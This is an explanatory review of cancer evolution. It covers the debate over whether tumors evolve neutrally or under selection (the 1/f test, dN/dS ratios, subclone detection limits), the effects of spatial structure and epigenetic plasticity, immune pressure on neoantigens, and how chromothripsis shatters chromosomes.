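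Tarabichi, Martincorena and colleagues (2018), in *Neutral tumor evolution?*, simulated tumors in which one subclone grew faster than the rest, mutated at a different rate, or both. They counted a subclone as detectable if it made up 10 to 90% of the tumor. When cells divided, died and mutated at random, 53.5% of the tumors with selection still reached an *R*² of 0.98 and so passed as neutral. Some neutral tumors failed the test, because random variation can bend the curve of a single tumor even if the average over many tumors is straight. Using 1,919 simulated tumors of each kind, the team also tested whether *R*² could distinguish a neutral tumor from one with selection. It did so correctly only 42% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

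McDonald, Chakrabarti and Michor made a similar argument from their own simulations in another of the letters. The test's developers answered in Heide, Zapata and Williams's *Reply to ‘Neutral tumor evolution?’* (2018). According to Bozic and colleagues, the developers argued that the misclassified tumors had extreme settings, a strong driver that arose early and quickly took over the whole tumor, or a weak driver that arose too late to become common enough to detect.

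The complaint about extreme settings is partly justified. Tarabichi and colleagues let the subclone's mutation rate range from one eighth to 64 times that of the rest of the tumor. McDonald's team stopped their simulations at a thousand or a million cells, which takes only 10 or 20 rounds of division. *Signatures of neutral evolution in exponentially growing tumors* points out that they needed implausibly frequent driver mutations to see any effect in that time.

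The same paper proves that selection does change the curve in a simple model, where ordinary cells grow at rate λ₀ and keep producing fitter lineages that all grow at rate λ₁. The number of driver mutations above a low frequency *f* is then roughly proportional to (1/*f*)^α, where α = λ₀/λ₁. If the fitter cells grow twice as fast, α is 0.5, and halving the frequency multiplies the count by about 1.4, instead of 2 without selection. With enough data, one could tell the two curves apart. But the proof leaves out sequencing errors and sampling, and the test covers only a narrow range of frequencies.

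The rest of the developers' reply is partly about whether the word "neutral" should describe a tumor whose fitter lineage has already taken over or is still too rare to detect.

### Copy number and sequencing depth

Errors in VAFs can bias the result in either direction. Williams and colleagues tried to limit them by using only DNA with a normal copy number and a narrow range of VAFs. Tarabichi and colleagues reply that 37% of the tumors had undergone whole-genome doubling. A truncal mutation that arises after the doubling is on one of four copies, so in a sample with a purity of 0.7 its VAF is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2), or about 0.21. That is inside the test's range of 0.12 to 0.24, so a cluster of such mutations can make a neutral tumor look selected.

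Copy-number errors can also hide selection. According to Sud and Houlston's *Moving beyond the neutral-Darwinian dichotomy to inform precision oncology* (2026), Noorbakhsh and Chuang's *Uncertainties in tumor allele frequencies limit power to infer evolutionary pressures* (2017) showed that far fewer tumors look neutral after correction for copy number. The third of the 2018 letters, Balaparya and De's *Revisiting signatures of neutral tumor evolution in the light of complexity*, also concerned the complexity of real cancer genomes.

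Shallow sequencing hides selection by blurring the peak that a subclone produces. At a depth of 30 reads, the measured VAFs of mutations with a true VAF of 0.22 have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the peak spreads across and beyond the test's range, which is only 0.12 wide. At 500 reads, the standard deviation is about 0.02. Sud and Houlston simulated a subclone that failed the test at high depth but passed it at low depth.

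### What does a pass prove?

The 1/*f* test treats neutrality as the null hypothesis, and failing to reject that hypothesis does not show that it is true. Six heads in ten tosses, for example, is consistent with a fair coin but also with one that lands heads 60% of the time. Tarabichi and colleagues, who make this point about the test, add that researchers in population genetics, ecology and cultural evolution tried similar tests and eventually found them inadequate, because variant frequencies don't contain enough information to rule out selection.

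In defense of the test, Sottoriva and colleagues call neutral evolution the null model of molecular evolution, against which researchers can detect selection. That justifies assuming neutrality at first, but not concluding that every tumor that passes the test is neutral.

*Punctuated evolution of canonical genomic aberrations in uveal melanoma*, a 2018 study of an eye cancer, nonetheless used the test in that way. It found that all 12 whole genomes it tested were well above the threshold, and concluded that little selection continues after the early drivers. The conclusion may be right, because other evidence in the study also suggested that the important changes came early, but the fact that all 12 genomes passed the test would not be enough to establish it.

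### A short time in which to see a driver

Bozic and colleagues found that the test can detect a new driver only during part of its spread, a limit that better sequencing would not remove. For a long time, the driver is too rare to affect the curve. Once it is common, it soon dominates the tumor and looks truncal.

In an example from *Signatures of neutral evolution in exponentially growing tumors*, ordinary cells divide once per unit of time and their numbers grow by 2% on average, while cells with a driver mutation grow by 3.5%. For the driver's share to rise from 20% to 80%, the ratio of fitter to ordinary cells must increase 16-fold, from 1:4 to 4:1, which takes ln(16)/0.015, or about 185 units. A tumor growing at 2% needs roughly a thousand units to reach a billion cells.

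Bozic and colleagues calculated that the chance of finding a driver in this 20 to 80% range stayed below 60% across a wide range of growth rates, mutation rates and tumor sizes. For a driver that raises a moderately fast tumor's net growth rate by 30%, the chance was below 15% in tumors of up to a billion cells. In a tumor where most new cells die, that 30% increase corresponds to an advantage of only about 2% per division.

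The problem also arises in populations that are not well mixed. In a three-dimensional model, the chance was below 60% for 33 of 36 combinations of settings, and 68% at most. When Bozic and colleagues allowed for a second driver inside the first subclone, the average chance of seeing at least one was 43%. It was 18% in the narrower range that the 1/*f* test uses (24 to 48% of the cells).

### Estimating a subclone's age and advantage

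In 2018, Williams and colleagues published a method that, unlike the yes-or-no test, looks for a selected subclone and estimates its growth advantage. In a simplified case, suppose no tumor cells die and a pure sample has a cluster of 60 mutations at a VAF of 0.15, so the subclone makes up 30% of the cells. If a cell gains 10 mutations per division, the subclone's founder arose six divisions after the tumor's first cell, when the tumor had 64 cells.

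A tumor of a billion cells has doubled about 30 times. If a subclone arose after six doublings, when the tumor had 64 cells, it would make up one cell in 64, or 1.6%, of the final tumor without a growth advantage. To reach 30% in the remaining 24 doublings, it must have grown about 20% faster than the rest. The number of mutations in the subclone's cluster gives its age, and its age and size together give its advantage.

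The estimated advantage depends heavily on the mutation rate. If cells gain only five mutations per division, the same cluster represents 12 divisions, and the subclone must have grown about 60% faster. Programs therefore estimate the mutation rate and the advantage together.

Tarabichi and colleagues considered the 2018 method an important advance, but objected that it detects only large fitness differences and that its developers still called the remaining tumors neutral. *Clonal selection confers distinct evolutionary trajectories in BRAF-driven cancers* (2019) adds that such methods miss older sweeps because they rely on mutations that arose during a recent sweep.

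*Detecting and quantifying clonal selection in somatic stem cells* (Körber, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on healthy tissue, where the number of stem cells stays roughly constant in adults. A selected clone appears as a shoulder in the curve. The shoulder is higher if the clone began later in life, because its founder had more mutations by then, and it moves to higher VAFs as the clone expands. In simulations, the method reliably detected clones that made up more than about 40% of the cells at a depth of 30 reads, 10% at 90 reads and 2% at 270 reads.

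Unlike most methods of this kind, this one could also be checked against family trees built from single blood stem cells. The trees dated one clone to 45–50 years before sampling and another to 25–30 years, and the curve method gave very similar ages. This agreement shows that a variant allele frequency (VAF) curve can contain usable information about selection, although selection is harder to detect in tumors because their growth rates change and their chromosomes are damaged.

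### Comparing protein-changing and silent mutations

Another way to detect selection is to count mutations rather than measure their frequencies. Cells read a gene in groups of three DNA letters, and each group specifies one building block of a protein. Several groups specify the same block, so some mutations, called *silent* mutations, leave the protein unchanged. Silent mutations are nearly always neutral, so researchers can use their number to estimate how many protein-changing mutations to expect without selection.

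The ratio *dN/dS* is the rate of protein-changing mutations divided by the rate of silent ones, after allowing for how many mutations of each kind are possible. A ratio above 1 means selection has favored some protein-changing mutations, and a ratio below 1 means it has removed some.

For example, suppose random mutation in a set of genes produces three protein-changing mutations for every silent one. If tumors have 100 silent mutations in those genes, one would expect 300 protein-changing ones. If they actually have 585, *dN/dS* is 585/300, or 1.95. The extra 285 mutations are 49% of the 585, so about half of the protein-changing mutations are drivers. In general, the share of drivers is 1 − 1/(*dN/dS*) if selection removes very few mutations. The calculation doesn't identify which mutations are drivers.

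In *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues*, Martincorena, Raine and colleagues (2017) found exactly this ratio, 1.95, when they pooled 369 known cancer genes in 689 breast cancers. The full study covered 7,664 tumors of 29 types. Its model used 192 mutation rates because some DNA letters mutate more readily than others, depending on their neighbors. The researchers also took care to exclude inherited variants. Natural selection has already removed many harmful protein-changing variants from the human population, so mistaking inherited variants for new mutations lowers the ratio and can look like negative selection.

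Martincorena and colleagues found 179 genes under positive selection. They estimate that a tumor typically has about four protein-changing driver substitutions, ranging from fewer than one in thyroid and testicular cancers to more than 10 in endometrial and colorectal cancers. About half of these substitutions are outside the 369 known cancer genes. Negative selection was weak, removing fewer than one coding mutation per tumor on average. By contrast, it removes at least 94% of protein-altering mutations between two species of gut bacteria.

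This study found clear positive selection in the 369 cancer genes it used. Some reviews still cite it as evidence for neutral evolution because the ratio across all genes was close to 1, and Sud and Houlston incorrectly describe it as finding ratios near 1 in 192 well-established cancer genes. The overall ratio is near 1 because passengers vastly outnumber drivers. In head and neck cancer, about 5% of protein-changing mutations are drivers, which gives a ratio of only 1.05 (1/0.95). Nearly all of a tumor's mutations can be neutral even though a few drivers determine which lineages take over.

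The 7,664-tumor study does not settle the dispute about tumor growth because its estimates combine truncal and subclonal mutations, so all four drivers could have been in the founding cell. Martincorena and colleagues found no consistent difference in the number of drivers between stage I and stage IV tumors, which fits the idea that most point-mutation drivers arise early. But they compared different patients, and *dN/dS* does not cover copy-number alterations.

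Tarabichi and colleagues therefore calculated *dN/dS* separately for subclonal mutations in tumors that had passed the 1/*f* test. The ratio should have been about 1 if those tumors were neutral, but it was significantly higher in 192 cancer genes. According to *Signatures of neutral evolution in exponentially growing tumors*, the test's developers repeated the analysis on publicly available cancer data and found no ratio significantly different from 1.

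The difference might come from how mutations are classified as subclonal. Truncal mutations include many drivers, so misclassifying a few of them as subclonal would raise the subclonal ratio. But a tumor has few subclonal mutations in cancer genes, so an analysis can easily miss real selection.

### How many tumors show selection?

Estimates differ widely, partly because the methods detect different things:

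| Source | Tumors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, 2018, as reported by Bozic and colleagues | Colon cancers | Selected subclone in 21% |
| Same study | Stomach cancers | Selected subclone in 29% |
| Same study | Metastases | Selected subclone in 53% |
| *Punctuated evolution of canonical genomic aberrations in uveal melanoma* | 12 eye cancers | All fit the neutral curve |

Bozic and colleagues say that percentages like those of Williams and colleagues would be expected even if every tumor had a subclonal driver. If a method detects 43% of the tumors that have one, finding selection in 21% of colon cancers implies that about half have a subclonal driver. If it detects only 21%, the same result implies that all of them do. Apart from any false positives, the observed percentage is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

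Some tumors still look neutral even with deeper sequencing and extra samples. *Inferring ongoing cancer evolution from single tumour biopsies using synthetic supervised learning* trained a program on simulated tumors and applied it to 78 samples of 10 cancer types, with an average depth above 60 reads. The program found a selected subclone in half of the samples, and neutral growth adequately explained the other half. In the DNA that the program analyzed, only 26% of the samples with a selected subclone had a small mutation in a known driver gene. The rest may have had a copy-number change or an unknown driver, or the program may have been wrong.

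*Phenotypic plasticity and genetic control in colorectal cancer evolution* compared models with and without selection in 27 colorectal tumors, using several regions of each. Seven tumors (26%) had strong evidence of a selected subclone, and another five had weak evidence of selection. In four of the seven, the selected subclone had a plausible driver, such as a *KRAS* or *PTEN* mutation. Finding a suspected driver in the branch that seems to have grown too fast is much better evidence of selection than a curve alone.

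The largest survey of subclones, *Characterizing genetic intra-tumor heterogeneity across 2,658 human cancer genomes* (Dentro and colleagues, 2021), found distinct subclones in about 95% of the tumors with enough data, and positive selection of subclonal drivers in most cancer types. The 95% counts tumors with subclones, whether or not those subclones were under selection. Bozic and colleagues note that some large subclones have no working driver and may have grown large by drift. One study of chronic lymphocytic leukemia concluded that this was true of most large subclones.

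Multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow, seems to show the opposite pattern from the eye cancer. In *Spatial genomic heterogeneity in multiple myeloma revealed by multi-region sequencing*, Rasche, Chavan and colleagues (2017) applied the 1/*f* test to 99 samples from newly diagnosed patients. They excluded the 62 samples with fewer than 12 mutations in the test's range, and none of the remaining 37 looked neutral.

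That result is not decisive, because with only a dozen or so mutations, a neutral tumor can fall below the threshold by chance. Tarabichi and colleagues also cite a later myeloma study in which some tumors did fit the curve. The mutations that Rasche and colleagues found are better evidence. In 25 patients, different clones dominated different sites. One patient had a *KRAS* mutation at one site, a *BRAF* mutation at another, and two different *STAT3* mutations at separate sites. Larger growths also had more unique mutations. Local drivers may have made them grow, but they could also have collected more passenger mutations because they were older.

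### Facts and null models

Sud and Houlston argue that researchers should place tumors on a continuum instead of sorting them into neutral and selected. The continuum runs from near-neutral growth, through weak or local selection, to strong selection, in which favored cells replace most of the tumor. A tumor's position may vary between regions and change over time. In glioblastoma, for example, *The evolutionary pattern of mutations in glioblastoma reveals therapy-mediated selection* found that tumors fit neutral evolution more closely at diagnosis than after the cancer returned. Spatial barriers and reversible changes in cell behavior add further complications.

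They are almost certainly right about the continuum, since a selection coefficient can take any value from zero upward. To find out where most tumors lie on it, researchers need to know how strong subclonal drivers usually are, and so how many of them the existing methods miss. Samples taken from the same patients over time could help answer this. The conflict over *dN/dS* is about whether subclonal drivers are more common than chance predicts in the tumors that pass the 1/*f* test. Larger data sets with more reliable copy numbers should resolve it.

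When a tumor's data fit both neutral evolution and selection, the conclusion depends on the choice of null model. Someone who starts from neutrality will call the tumor neutral, while someone who starts from Nowell's theory will assume it has a hidden driver. They may agree about every mutation in the tumor, and even that a driver swept through it early on, but differ only over whether to call what followed "neutral." For many of these tumors, "undetermined" would be more accurate and safer. Sud and Houlston warn that wrongly assuming neutrality could lead doctors to undertreat a cancer with a hidden resistant subclone, while wrongly assuming strong selection could expose patients to needlessly toxic treatment.

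## How do space and reversible cell states change the picture?

The 1/*f* curve and the usual formula for a selective sweep both assume that a tumor is well mixed, so that all cells compete equally with each other. In a solid tumor, as Ling and colleagues noted, cells compete mostly with their neighbors. Cells deep inside may also lack the room or oxygen to divide, so a lineage can spread because of its location.

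DNA sequencing also misses differences between cells that have the same mutations, including the epigenetic changes that Nowell allowed for.

### Growth at the edge

In the Big Bang example, where every cell divides and none die, a tumor grows exponentially from a million cells to a billion in about ten rounds of division.

Now suppose that only the outermost layer of cells can divide. Each round then adds one layer, so the radius grows at a constant speed. A ball of *N* cells has a radius of about (3*N*/4π)^(1/3) cell widths, which is 62 for a million cells and 620 for a billion, so the same growth takes about 560 rounds.

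| | Every cell divides | Only the outer layer divides |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds from a million to a billion cells | 10 | about 560 |
| Cells that can divide at the start | 1,000,000 | about 48,000 |
| Average final descendants of each of those cells | 1,000 | about 21,000 |

With edge growth, a mutation that gives no growth advantage ends up in about 21,000 cells on average if it occurs in one of the 48,000 surface cells. A mutation in an interior cell stays in that one cell, even if it would have doubled the cell's division rate. Being at the surface raises a lineage's share of the tumor about 21-fold on average, compared with 1.6-fold for the driver in the Big Bang example.

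The average doesn't show how much luck affects individual lineages. As the tumor expands, some lineages at its surface fan out, while others get trapped inside when their neighbors grow over them. A fitter lineage can be trapped this way while it is still small. Biologists call it *surfing* when a mutation becomes common because it is carried along at the advancing edge.

Solid tumors can grow at the edge or throughout their volume. In the liver tumor that Ling and colleagues mapped, newer subclones lay on the outer edge of older ones, as edge growth would predict. But *High-density sampling reveals volume growth in human tumours* found growth throughout the volume of three encapsulated liver tumors. Mutations were widely scattered, and simulations in which dividing cells pushed each other aside produced the same amount of scatter. A mutation that is rare in one sample may therefore be common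 elsewhere in the tumor, so its rarity doesn't show that it arose late.

### Four tissue structures, one set of rules

Noble, Burri and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial structure governs the mode of tumour evolution*, tested how much tissue structure alone could change the outcome. They simulated tumors growing from one cell to a million, with 100 runs for each of four structures. Every run used the same rules for mutation and fitness, with one driver mutation per 100,000 divisions and an average fitness advantage of 10%. They also adjusted how readily cells spread so that all the tumors took about the same time to grow.

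They classified each tumor by its average number of drivers per cell and by its diversity, *D*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each clone's share of the tumor. *D* is 1 for a tumor with one clone and 4 for a tumor with four equal clones. The last two columns show how often the simulations produced the listed outcome.

| Structure | How cells spread | Typical outcome | Standard settings | Varied settings |
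|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in leukemia | All cells mix | Selective sweeps | 99% | 83% |
| Glands of 8,192 cells | Glands split in two | Ever more branches (*D* above 20) | 98% | 39% |
| Glands of 512 cells | Cells invade nearby glands and normal tissue | A few main branches (*D* from 3.3 to 20) | 94% | 62% |
| No glands | Growth only at the edge | Nearly neutral | 99% | 85% |

When a tumor grows by its glands splitting, a driver mutation can take over its own gland but rarely spreads beyond it, so neighboring glands end up with different drivers. When cells can invade neighboring glands, a fitter lineage spreads much further, until it meets competing lineages with their own drivers. Barriers don't always slow evolution. In the simulations of *Normal tissue architecture determines the evolutionary course of cancer*, evolution was faster when cells could move between partly separated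 regions, as they can in the ducts of the breast.

In Noble and colleagues' invasive model, normal cells slow the tumor's growth, so a driver mutation can spread inside the tumor about as fast as the tumor expands. When the researchers removed the normal cells, the tumor expanded faster than drivers could spread, and the evolutionary trees became more star-shaped or highly branched.

In the last column of the table, which covers other settings such as different mutation rates, only 39% of the tumors with splitting glands showed the expected pattern. So although structure matters a great deal, it doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

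Real solid tumors most resemble the model with small glands and invading cells. Of 35 data points from kidney, lung, breast and other solid cancers, 28 fell in the range of moderate branching. The fit was closest when the average driver mutation gave a 20% advantage, twice the standard setting. But Noble and colleagues warn that chance makes simulated tumors with the same structure differ almost as much as real tumors do, so researchers can infer little about a tumor's tissue structure from its family tree.

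In the simulations with spatial structure, neutral growth did not produce a straight 1/*f* line, and tumors with selection sometimes came closer to one. The straight line may therefore be the wrong null model in the dispute over whether solid tumors evolve neutrally.

Noble and colleagues list very rapid growth as another cause of near-neutral evolution besides edge growth, because it leaves selection little time to act. This could explain a result in *Phenotypic plasticity and genetic control in colorectal cancer evolution* that seems to conflict with the table. Among the 27 colorectal tumors in that paper, exponential growth was more common in those that looked neutral than in those with a selected subclone.

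### Which differences do cells inherit?

A neuron and a colon cell have the same DNA but use different genes. How actively a cell uses each gene is called *gene expression*. *Chromatin*, the combination of DNA and the proteins that package it, is one lasting influence on gene expression. A cell can easily read genes in open chromatin, while tight packing tends to keep genes silent.

Two studies published together in 2022 examined chromatin and gene expression in colorectal tumors from the same 30 patients. Heide, Househam and colleagues (2022), in *The co-evolution of the genome and epigenome in colorectal cancer*, collected 1,370 samples, mostly single glands, from 30 cancers and 8 adenomas. They made 1,207 chromatin profiles and sequenced 527 whole genomes.

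The same chromatin changes appeared in many patients, often near driver genes that had no mutation. For example, the region that switches on *CCDC6*, a gene that restrains tumors, had become less accessible in 12 of 24 cancers, but only 3 of the 30 cancers had a mutation in the gene. Almost 98% of the most frequent changes and those near known drivers showed no sign of being confined to part of a tumor, so they would belong on the trunk of the tumor's family tree.

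Heide and colleagues argue that the cells inherited these changes from a common ancestor. Opposite sides of a tumor shared them even though their surroundings probably differed, and so many changes are unlikely to have arisen separately on each side. The evidence of inheritance is weaker for differences within a tumor. Samples from the same region had more similar chromatin in 23 of 29 patients, but shared surroundings could also explain that. Chromatin differences increased with genetic distance in only 8 of the 29.

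The timing is uncertain too. Only 17% of the frequent changes in the cancers also appeared in adenomas from the same patients. Heide and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the changes arise when a tumor becomes malignant. But in *Epigenetically driven and early immune evasion in colorectal cancer evolution* (2025), Lakatos, Gunasri and colleagues, who studied the same group of patients, point out that the adenomas shared very few mutations with the cancers. The cancers had not grown out of those adenomas, so comparing the two can't show when a change occurred.

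The companion study, *Phenotypic plasticity and genetic control in colorectal cancer evolution*, tested whether gene expression follows ancestry. The researchers built family trees from the DNA of 114 samples from eight tumors, then used Pagel's λ to measure how closely the expression of each of 8,368 genes followed the trees. λ is 0 if related samples are no more alike in expression than unrelated ones, and about 1 if their similarity matches how much ancestry they share.

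In the median tumor, expression followed the evolutionary tree in 166 genes, or 2% of those tested, at the 5% significance level. Chance alone should produce about 5%, or 418 genes. After correction for the number of genes tested, only one of the eight tumors had any significant genes. The 2% doesn't measure how much of the total variation in expression follows the tree.

The researchers conclude that most of the variation is *plastic*, meaning independent of ancestry, but they did not watch any cell change state and change back. Random fluctuation would look the same in their data. So would many small inherited effects, because the study could reliably detect only large changes that arose early. Two other results suggest surroundings play a part. In 4 of 11 tumors, glands from the same region had similar expression, and expression differences were weakly related to the number of nearby immune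 cells.

Plasticity also affects diagnosis. Doctors can sort colorectal cancers into subtypes by gene expression, but under the most widely used scheme only 2 of 17 tumors had the same subtype in every sample.

The two studies' findings can both be true, although one found inheritance and the other mostly did not. Most of the chromatin changes were present throughout the tumor, so they can't explain differences between its parts. Open chromatin also allows a gene to be active but doesn't ensure that it is. Of the gene switches with frequent chromatin changes, 11% showed signs of altered expression. A cell may inherit a range of possible states, and its surroundings may determine which one it is in.

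Ogden, Metic and colleagues (2025), in *Phenotypic heterogeneity and plasticity in colorectal cancer metastasis*, found cells with both stem-like and tissue-repair features in areas where immune activity was suppressed. If cells switch between these states, one would expect to find some partway between them, although a single sample can't show which way they are changing.

### A memory of inflammation

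People with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the colon, are more likely to develop colorectal cancer. In *Clonal memory of colitis accumulates and promotes tumor growth*, Nagaraja, Ojeda-Miron and colleagues (2025) found an inherited change in mice that may help explain why. They gave the mice three courses of a chemical that injures the colon lining, then let them recover for three weeks.

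By then, more than 97% of the 246 genes that the injury had activated in stem cells were back to normal, but the chromatin remained unusually open at sites that bind AP-1, a group of proteins that activate genes for repair and growth. The effect was especially strong in about 9% of the stem cells, compared with under 2% in healthy mice. The later version of the study, *Epigenetic memory of colitis promotes tumour growth* (2026), reports that this epigenetic memory lasts for more than 100 days.

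To test whether cells inherit it, the researchers grew colon cells in the laboratory, away from the inflamed tissue, and labeled them with DNA barcodes that their descendants carried. Across 172 clones, cells from the same clone were more alike at the AP-1 sites than randomly chosen cells were.

The memory also affected tumors. When the researchers deleted *Apc*, mice that had recovered from colitis developed larger tumors than healthy mice, but not more of them. The earlier inflammation seems to have sped up growth after the mutation rather than helping tumors start.

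According to *From inflammation to regeneration*, a review of such work, a change should be called a memory only if it outlasts its cause, persists through cell division and alters a later response. The colitis experiments meet all three criteria. The review describes another mouse study in which an immune attack left intestinal stem cells with lasting changes that made them worse at producing new tissue, so a memory can also be a disadvantage.

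It is less clear that the stem cells with the strongest memory produce the largest tumors. About 9% of the tiny early growths in the recovered mice were exceptionally large, which is close to the share of stem cells with a strong memory, but Nagaraja and colleagues did not trace any of these growths back to such a cell.

### Immune pressure in different places

Some mutations produce altered protein fragments, called *neoantigens*, that immune cells can recognize on a cancer cell's surface. Immune cells can then kill the cell, but a change that hides the fragment can help the cell survive. Lakatos and colleagues looked for both kinds of change in 29 colorectal cancers.

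Fourteen of the cancers had genetic changes that help cells escape the immune system, and in 8 of these the changes were on the trunk of the evolutionary tree. Three cancers had several mutations in genes involved in displaying neoantigens, on separate branches. This is parallel evolution, like the repeated *SETD2* mutations in kidney tumors, and is good evidence of selection.

Nine of 25 cancers had chromatin changes at genes involved in displaying neoantigens, and 42 of the 45 changes reduced access to the DNA. None occurred with a mutation in the same gene, so DNA sequencing alone would have missed them. Their effect is uncertain because the affected genes' activity did not fall consistently.

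Immune pressure seemed fairly uniform across the main mass of a tumor but was stronger where the tumor was invading normal tissue. There, the neoantigens most likely to provoke an immune response were unusually scarce in small subclones of about 100 cells, as one would expect if immune cells were killing new subclones that carried them.

*Spatially resolved T cell receptor diversity mapping* found that different families of T cells, the immune cells that recognize neoantigens, dominated different regions of lung tumors. Sud and Houlston describe a 2026 study by Nagler and colleagues in which T cells gathered beside the subclones whose neoantigens they recognized. This suggests that the same mutation could put a lineage at a disadvantage in one part of a tumor but not in another, in which case the lineage's selection coefficient would depend on its location. It doesn't prove that the T cells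 were killing the subclones.

### Which states can selection act on?

Nowell's theory doesn't require mutations, only differences that cells inherit. How reliably they must inherit them depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose cells in a certain state leave 5% more descendants than their neighbors, but a fraction *u* of those descendants lose the state in each generation. If no other cells acquire it, the state becomes more common only if

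1.05 × (1 − *u*) > 1,

which means that *u* must be below about 4.8%. A state that lasts for 100 generations on average easily meets this condition, while one that lasts for ten does not. Selection can therefore spread a stable chromatin state much as it spreads a driver mutation. Sequencing would show a subclone that had grown unusually large, with no driver to explain it.

A state that cells enter and leave quickly doesn't show how they are related. Two cells may share it because both are short of oxygen, even if their last common ancestor lived years earlier, and two sister cells may differ because one is closer to a blood vessel. Selection can still favor the ability to switch states if that ability is heritable. But counting the cells in each state at one moment gives little information about which lineages are outcompeting others, and a state that protects cells from a drug may appear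 after treatment begins even if no resistant subclone existed beforehand.

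## Can a tumor's genome change in sudden bursts?

A tumor's genome can change in bursts, because a single faulty cell division can shatter a chromosome or double a cell's set of chromosomes. Researchers have shattered chromosomes in the laboratory and found both kinds of change in many patients' tumors. Showing that bursts account for most of a tumor's chromosome changes is harder, because gradual change can produce a very similar family tree of cells.

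### How a chromosome shatters

*Chromothripsis* is the shattering and faulty reassembly of one or a few chromosomes in a single event. The best-understood route takes about two cell divisions:

1. As a cell divides, one chromosome lags behind the others. The new nucleus forms without it, and a separate envelope closes around it. The result is a *micronucleus*, a tiny extra nucleus beside the main one.
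2. The envelope is defective and proteins don't pass through it properly, so the cell copies the DNA inside slowly and often incompletely. In *Mechanisms Generating Cancer Genome Complexity from a Single Cell Division Error*, intact micronuclei typically showed only 27% as much DNA copying as the main nucleus.
3. The chromosome breaks. More than half of micronuclei rupture and acquire DNA damage within one cell cycle, according to *Heritable transcriptional defects from aberrations of nuclear architecture*. *The Consequences of Chromosome Segregation Errors in Mitosis and Meiosis* explains that damage signals don't spread properly from a micronucleus to the rest of the cell, so the cell may divide anyway.
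4. The pieces end up in one or both daughter cells. Repair enzymes join the pieces that reach each daughter, in random order and often back to front.

A micronucleus usually contains only one or a few chromosomes, which explains why the damage leaves the rest of the genome alone.

Suppose the chromosome consists of eight segments, A to H, and the cell's other copy of it stays intact. One daughter receives four pieces and joins them in the order F, A, H, C:

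| Segment | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies on the intact chromosome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies on the rebuilt chromosome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Along the chromosome, the number of copies of DNA alternates between two and one. Where it is two, the cell still has DNA from both of the patient's parents.

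### One event or many?

*Massive Genomic Rearrangement Acquired in a Single Catastrophic Event during Cancer Development* (Stephens, Greenman and colleagues, 2011) first described this pattern, in a 62-year-old woman with chronic lymphocytic leukemia. Her cancer cells had 42 rearrangements involving one arm of chromosome 4, and the copy number alternated between one and two along that arm. When her cancer returned after treatment, 31 months after the first sample, the cells still had all of these rearrangements and no new ones, so whatever caused them had stopped before her diagnosis.

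The alternative is that the rearrangements accumulated one at a time over many cell divisions. Stephens and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times, adding the 239 rearrangements they had found on chromosome 15 in a colorectal cancer cell line one by one in random order. Some rearrangements duplicate DNA and others delete it, so the simulated chromosomes gained more distinct copy numbers as the rearrangements accumulated, and ended up with far more than the real chromosomes had.

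The simulation doesn't include selection, which might have eliminated cells with unusual copy numbers. A second argument is stronger because selection can't bring back deleted DNA. In the example above, an early deletion from B to G would have permanently removed C and F from that chromosome. On the cell line's chromosome 15, one position still had DNA from both parents even though 21 of the joins looked like deletions that spanned it. If the changes had happened one by one, each of those deletions would have had to come after another rearrangement had moved or copied the DNA out of the way. The same would have to be true of more than 20 other segments.

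The breaks were also close together. Seven of the leukemia patient's rearrangements fell within 30,000 DNA letters. This is weaker evidence because some parts of the genome break easily, although Stephens and colleagues knew of none that break this often.

They could not tell what had shattered the chromosomes. They suggested radiation, or a *chromosome bridge*, which forms when two chromosomes fuse and the dividing cell pulls them in opposite directions. Later experiments confirmed that bridges can cause chromothripsis, but the most direct evidence came from micronuclei.

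### Filming the cells, then sequencing them

Zhang, Spektor and colleagues (2015), in *Chromothripsis from DNA Damage in Micronuclei*, used the drug nocodazole to briefly stop human cells from dividing, because cells recovering from it often leave a chromosome behind. They filmed the cells and picked out those with a micronucleus that ruptured after DNA copying had begun. After each of these cells divided once, they separated and sequenced its two daughters.

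The researchers could identify the chromosome that had been in the micronucleus without looking for rearrangements, because the cell had copied it so poorly that one daughter ended up with more copies than the other, usually two versus one. In eight of nine pairs of daughters, this chromosome had many more rearrangements than the others, with a median enrichment of 12.5-fold. Ten pairs from cells without a micronucleus showed no similar pattern.

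One pair had the full pattern of chromothripsis. A copy of chromosome 3 had broken into dozens of fragments, and 97% of the detected fragments were in only one of the two daughters. Copy number therefore alternated along the chromosome in both daughters, and segments missing from one were generally present in the other. Much of the DNA missing from a tumor with chromothripsis may likewise have gone into a sister cell whose descendants, if it had any, didn't become part of the tumor.

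The experiment shows that one faulty division can produce chromothripsis, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in the body. Only three of the nine pairs had the alternating copy numbers, and two of these had just a few displaced fragments. The researchers had also reduced the cells' p53, a protein made from the *TP53* gene, because p53 normally stops cells from dividing after this kind of error.

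Evidence from patients' tumors also suggests that p53 matters. *Chromoanagenesis* describes a striking association between chromothripsis and inherited *TP53* mutations in medulloblastoma, a childhood brain cancer. The mutations may make chromosomes more likely to shatter, or they may just allow cells with shattered chromosomes to survive.

### From 2% of tumors to half

Stephens and colleagues found the pattern in 18 of 746 cancer cell lines (2.4%) and in 5 of 20 bone cancers, and estimated that at least 2 to 3% of all cancers have it. Later surveys found it much more often. Cortés-Ciriano, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehensive analysis of chromothripsis in 2,658 human cancers using whole-genome sequencing*, found it in more than half of the tumors in several cancer types. *The landscape of chromothripsis across adult cancer types* reports it in 49% of 634 tumors of 28 types. *Chromothripsis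 in myeloid malignancies* describes it as common in bone cancers and glioblastoma but relatively rare in myeloid blood cancers.

Better methods explain part of the increase. Stephens and colleagues used arrays for the cell lines, which measure copy number at fixed positions but don't show which pieces are joined. The result also depends on how many breaks a study requires to count a chromosome as shattered.

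These surveys count only events in cells that went on to form a detectable part of a tumor. Zhang and colleagues expect that shattering happens much more often and that most of the affected cells do badly.

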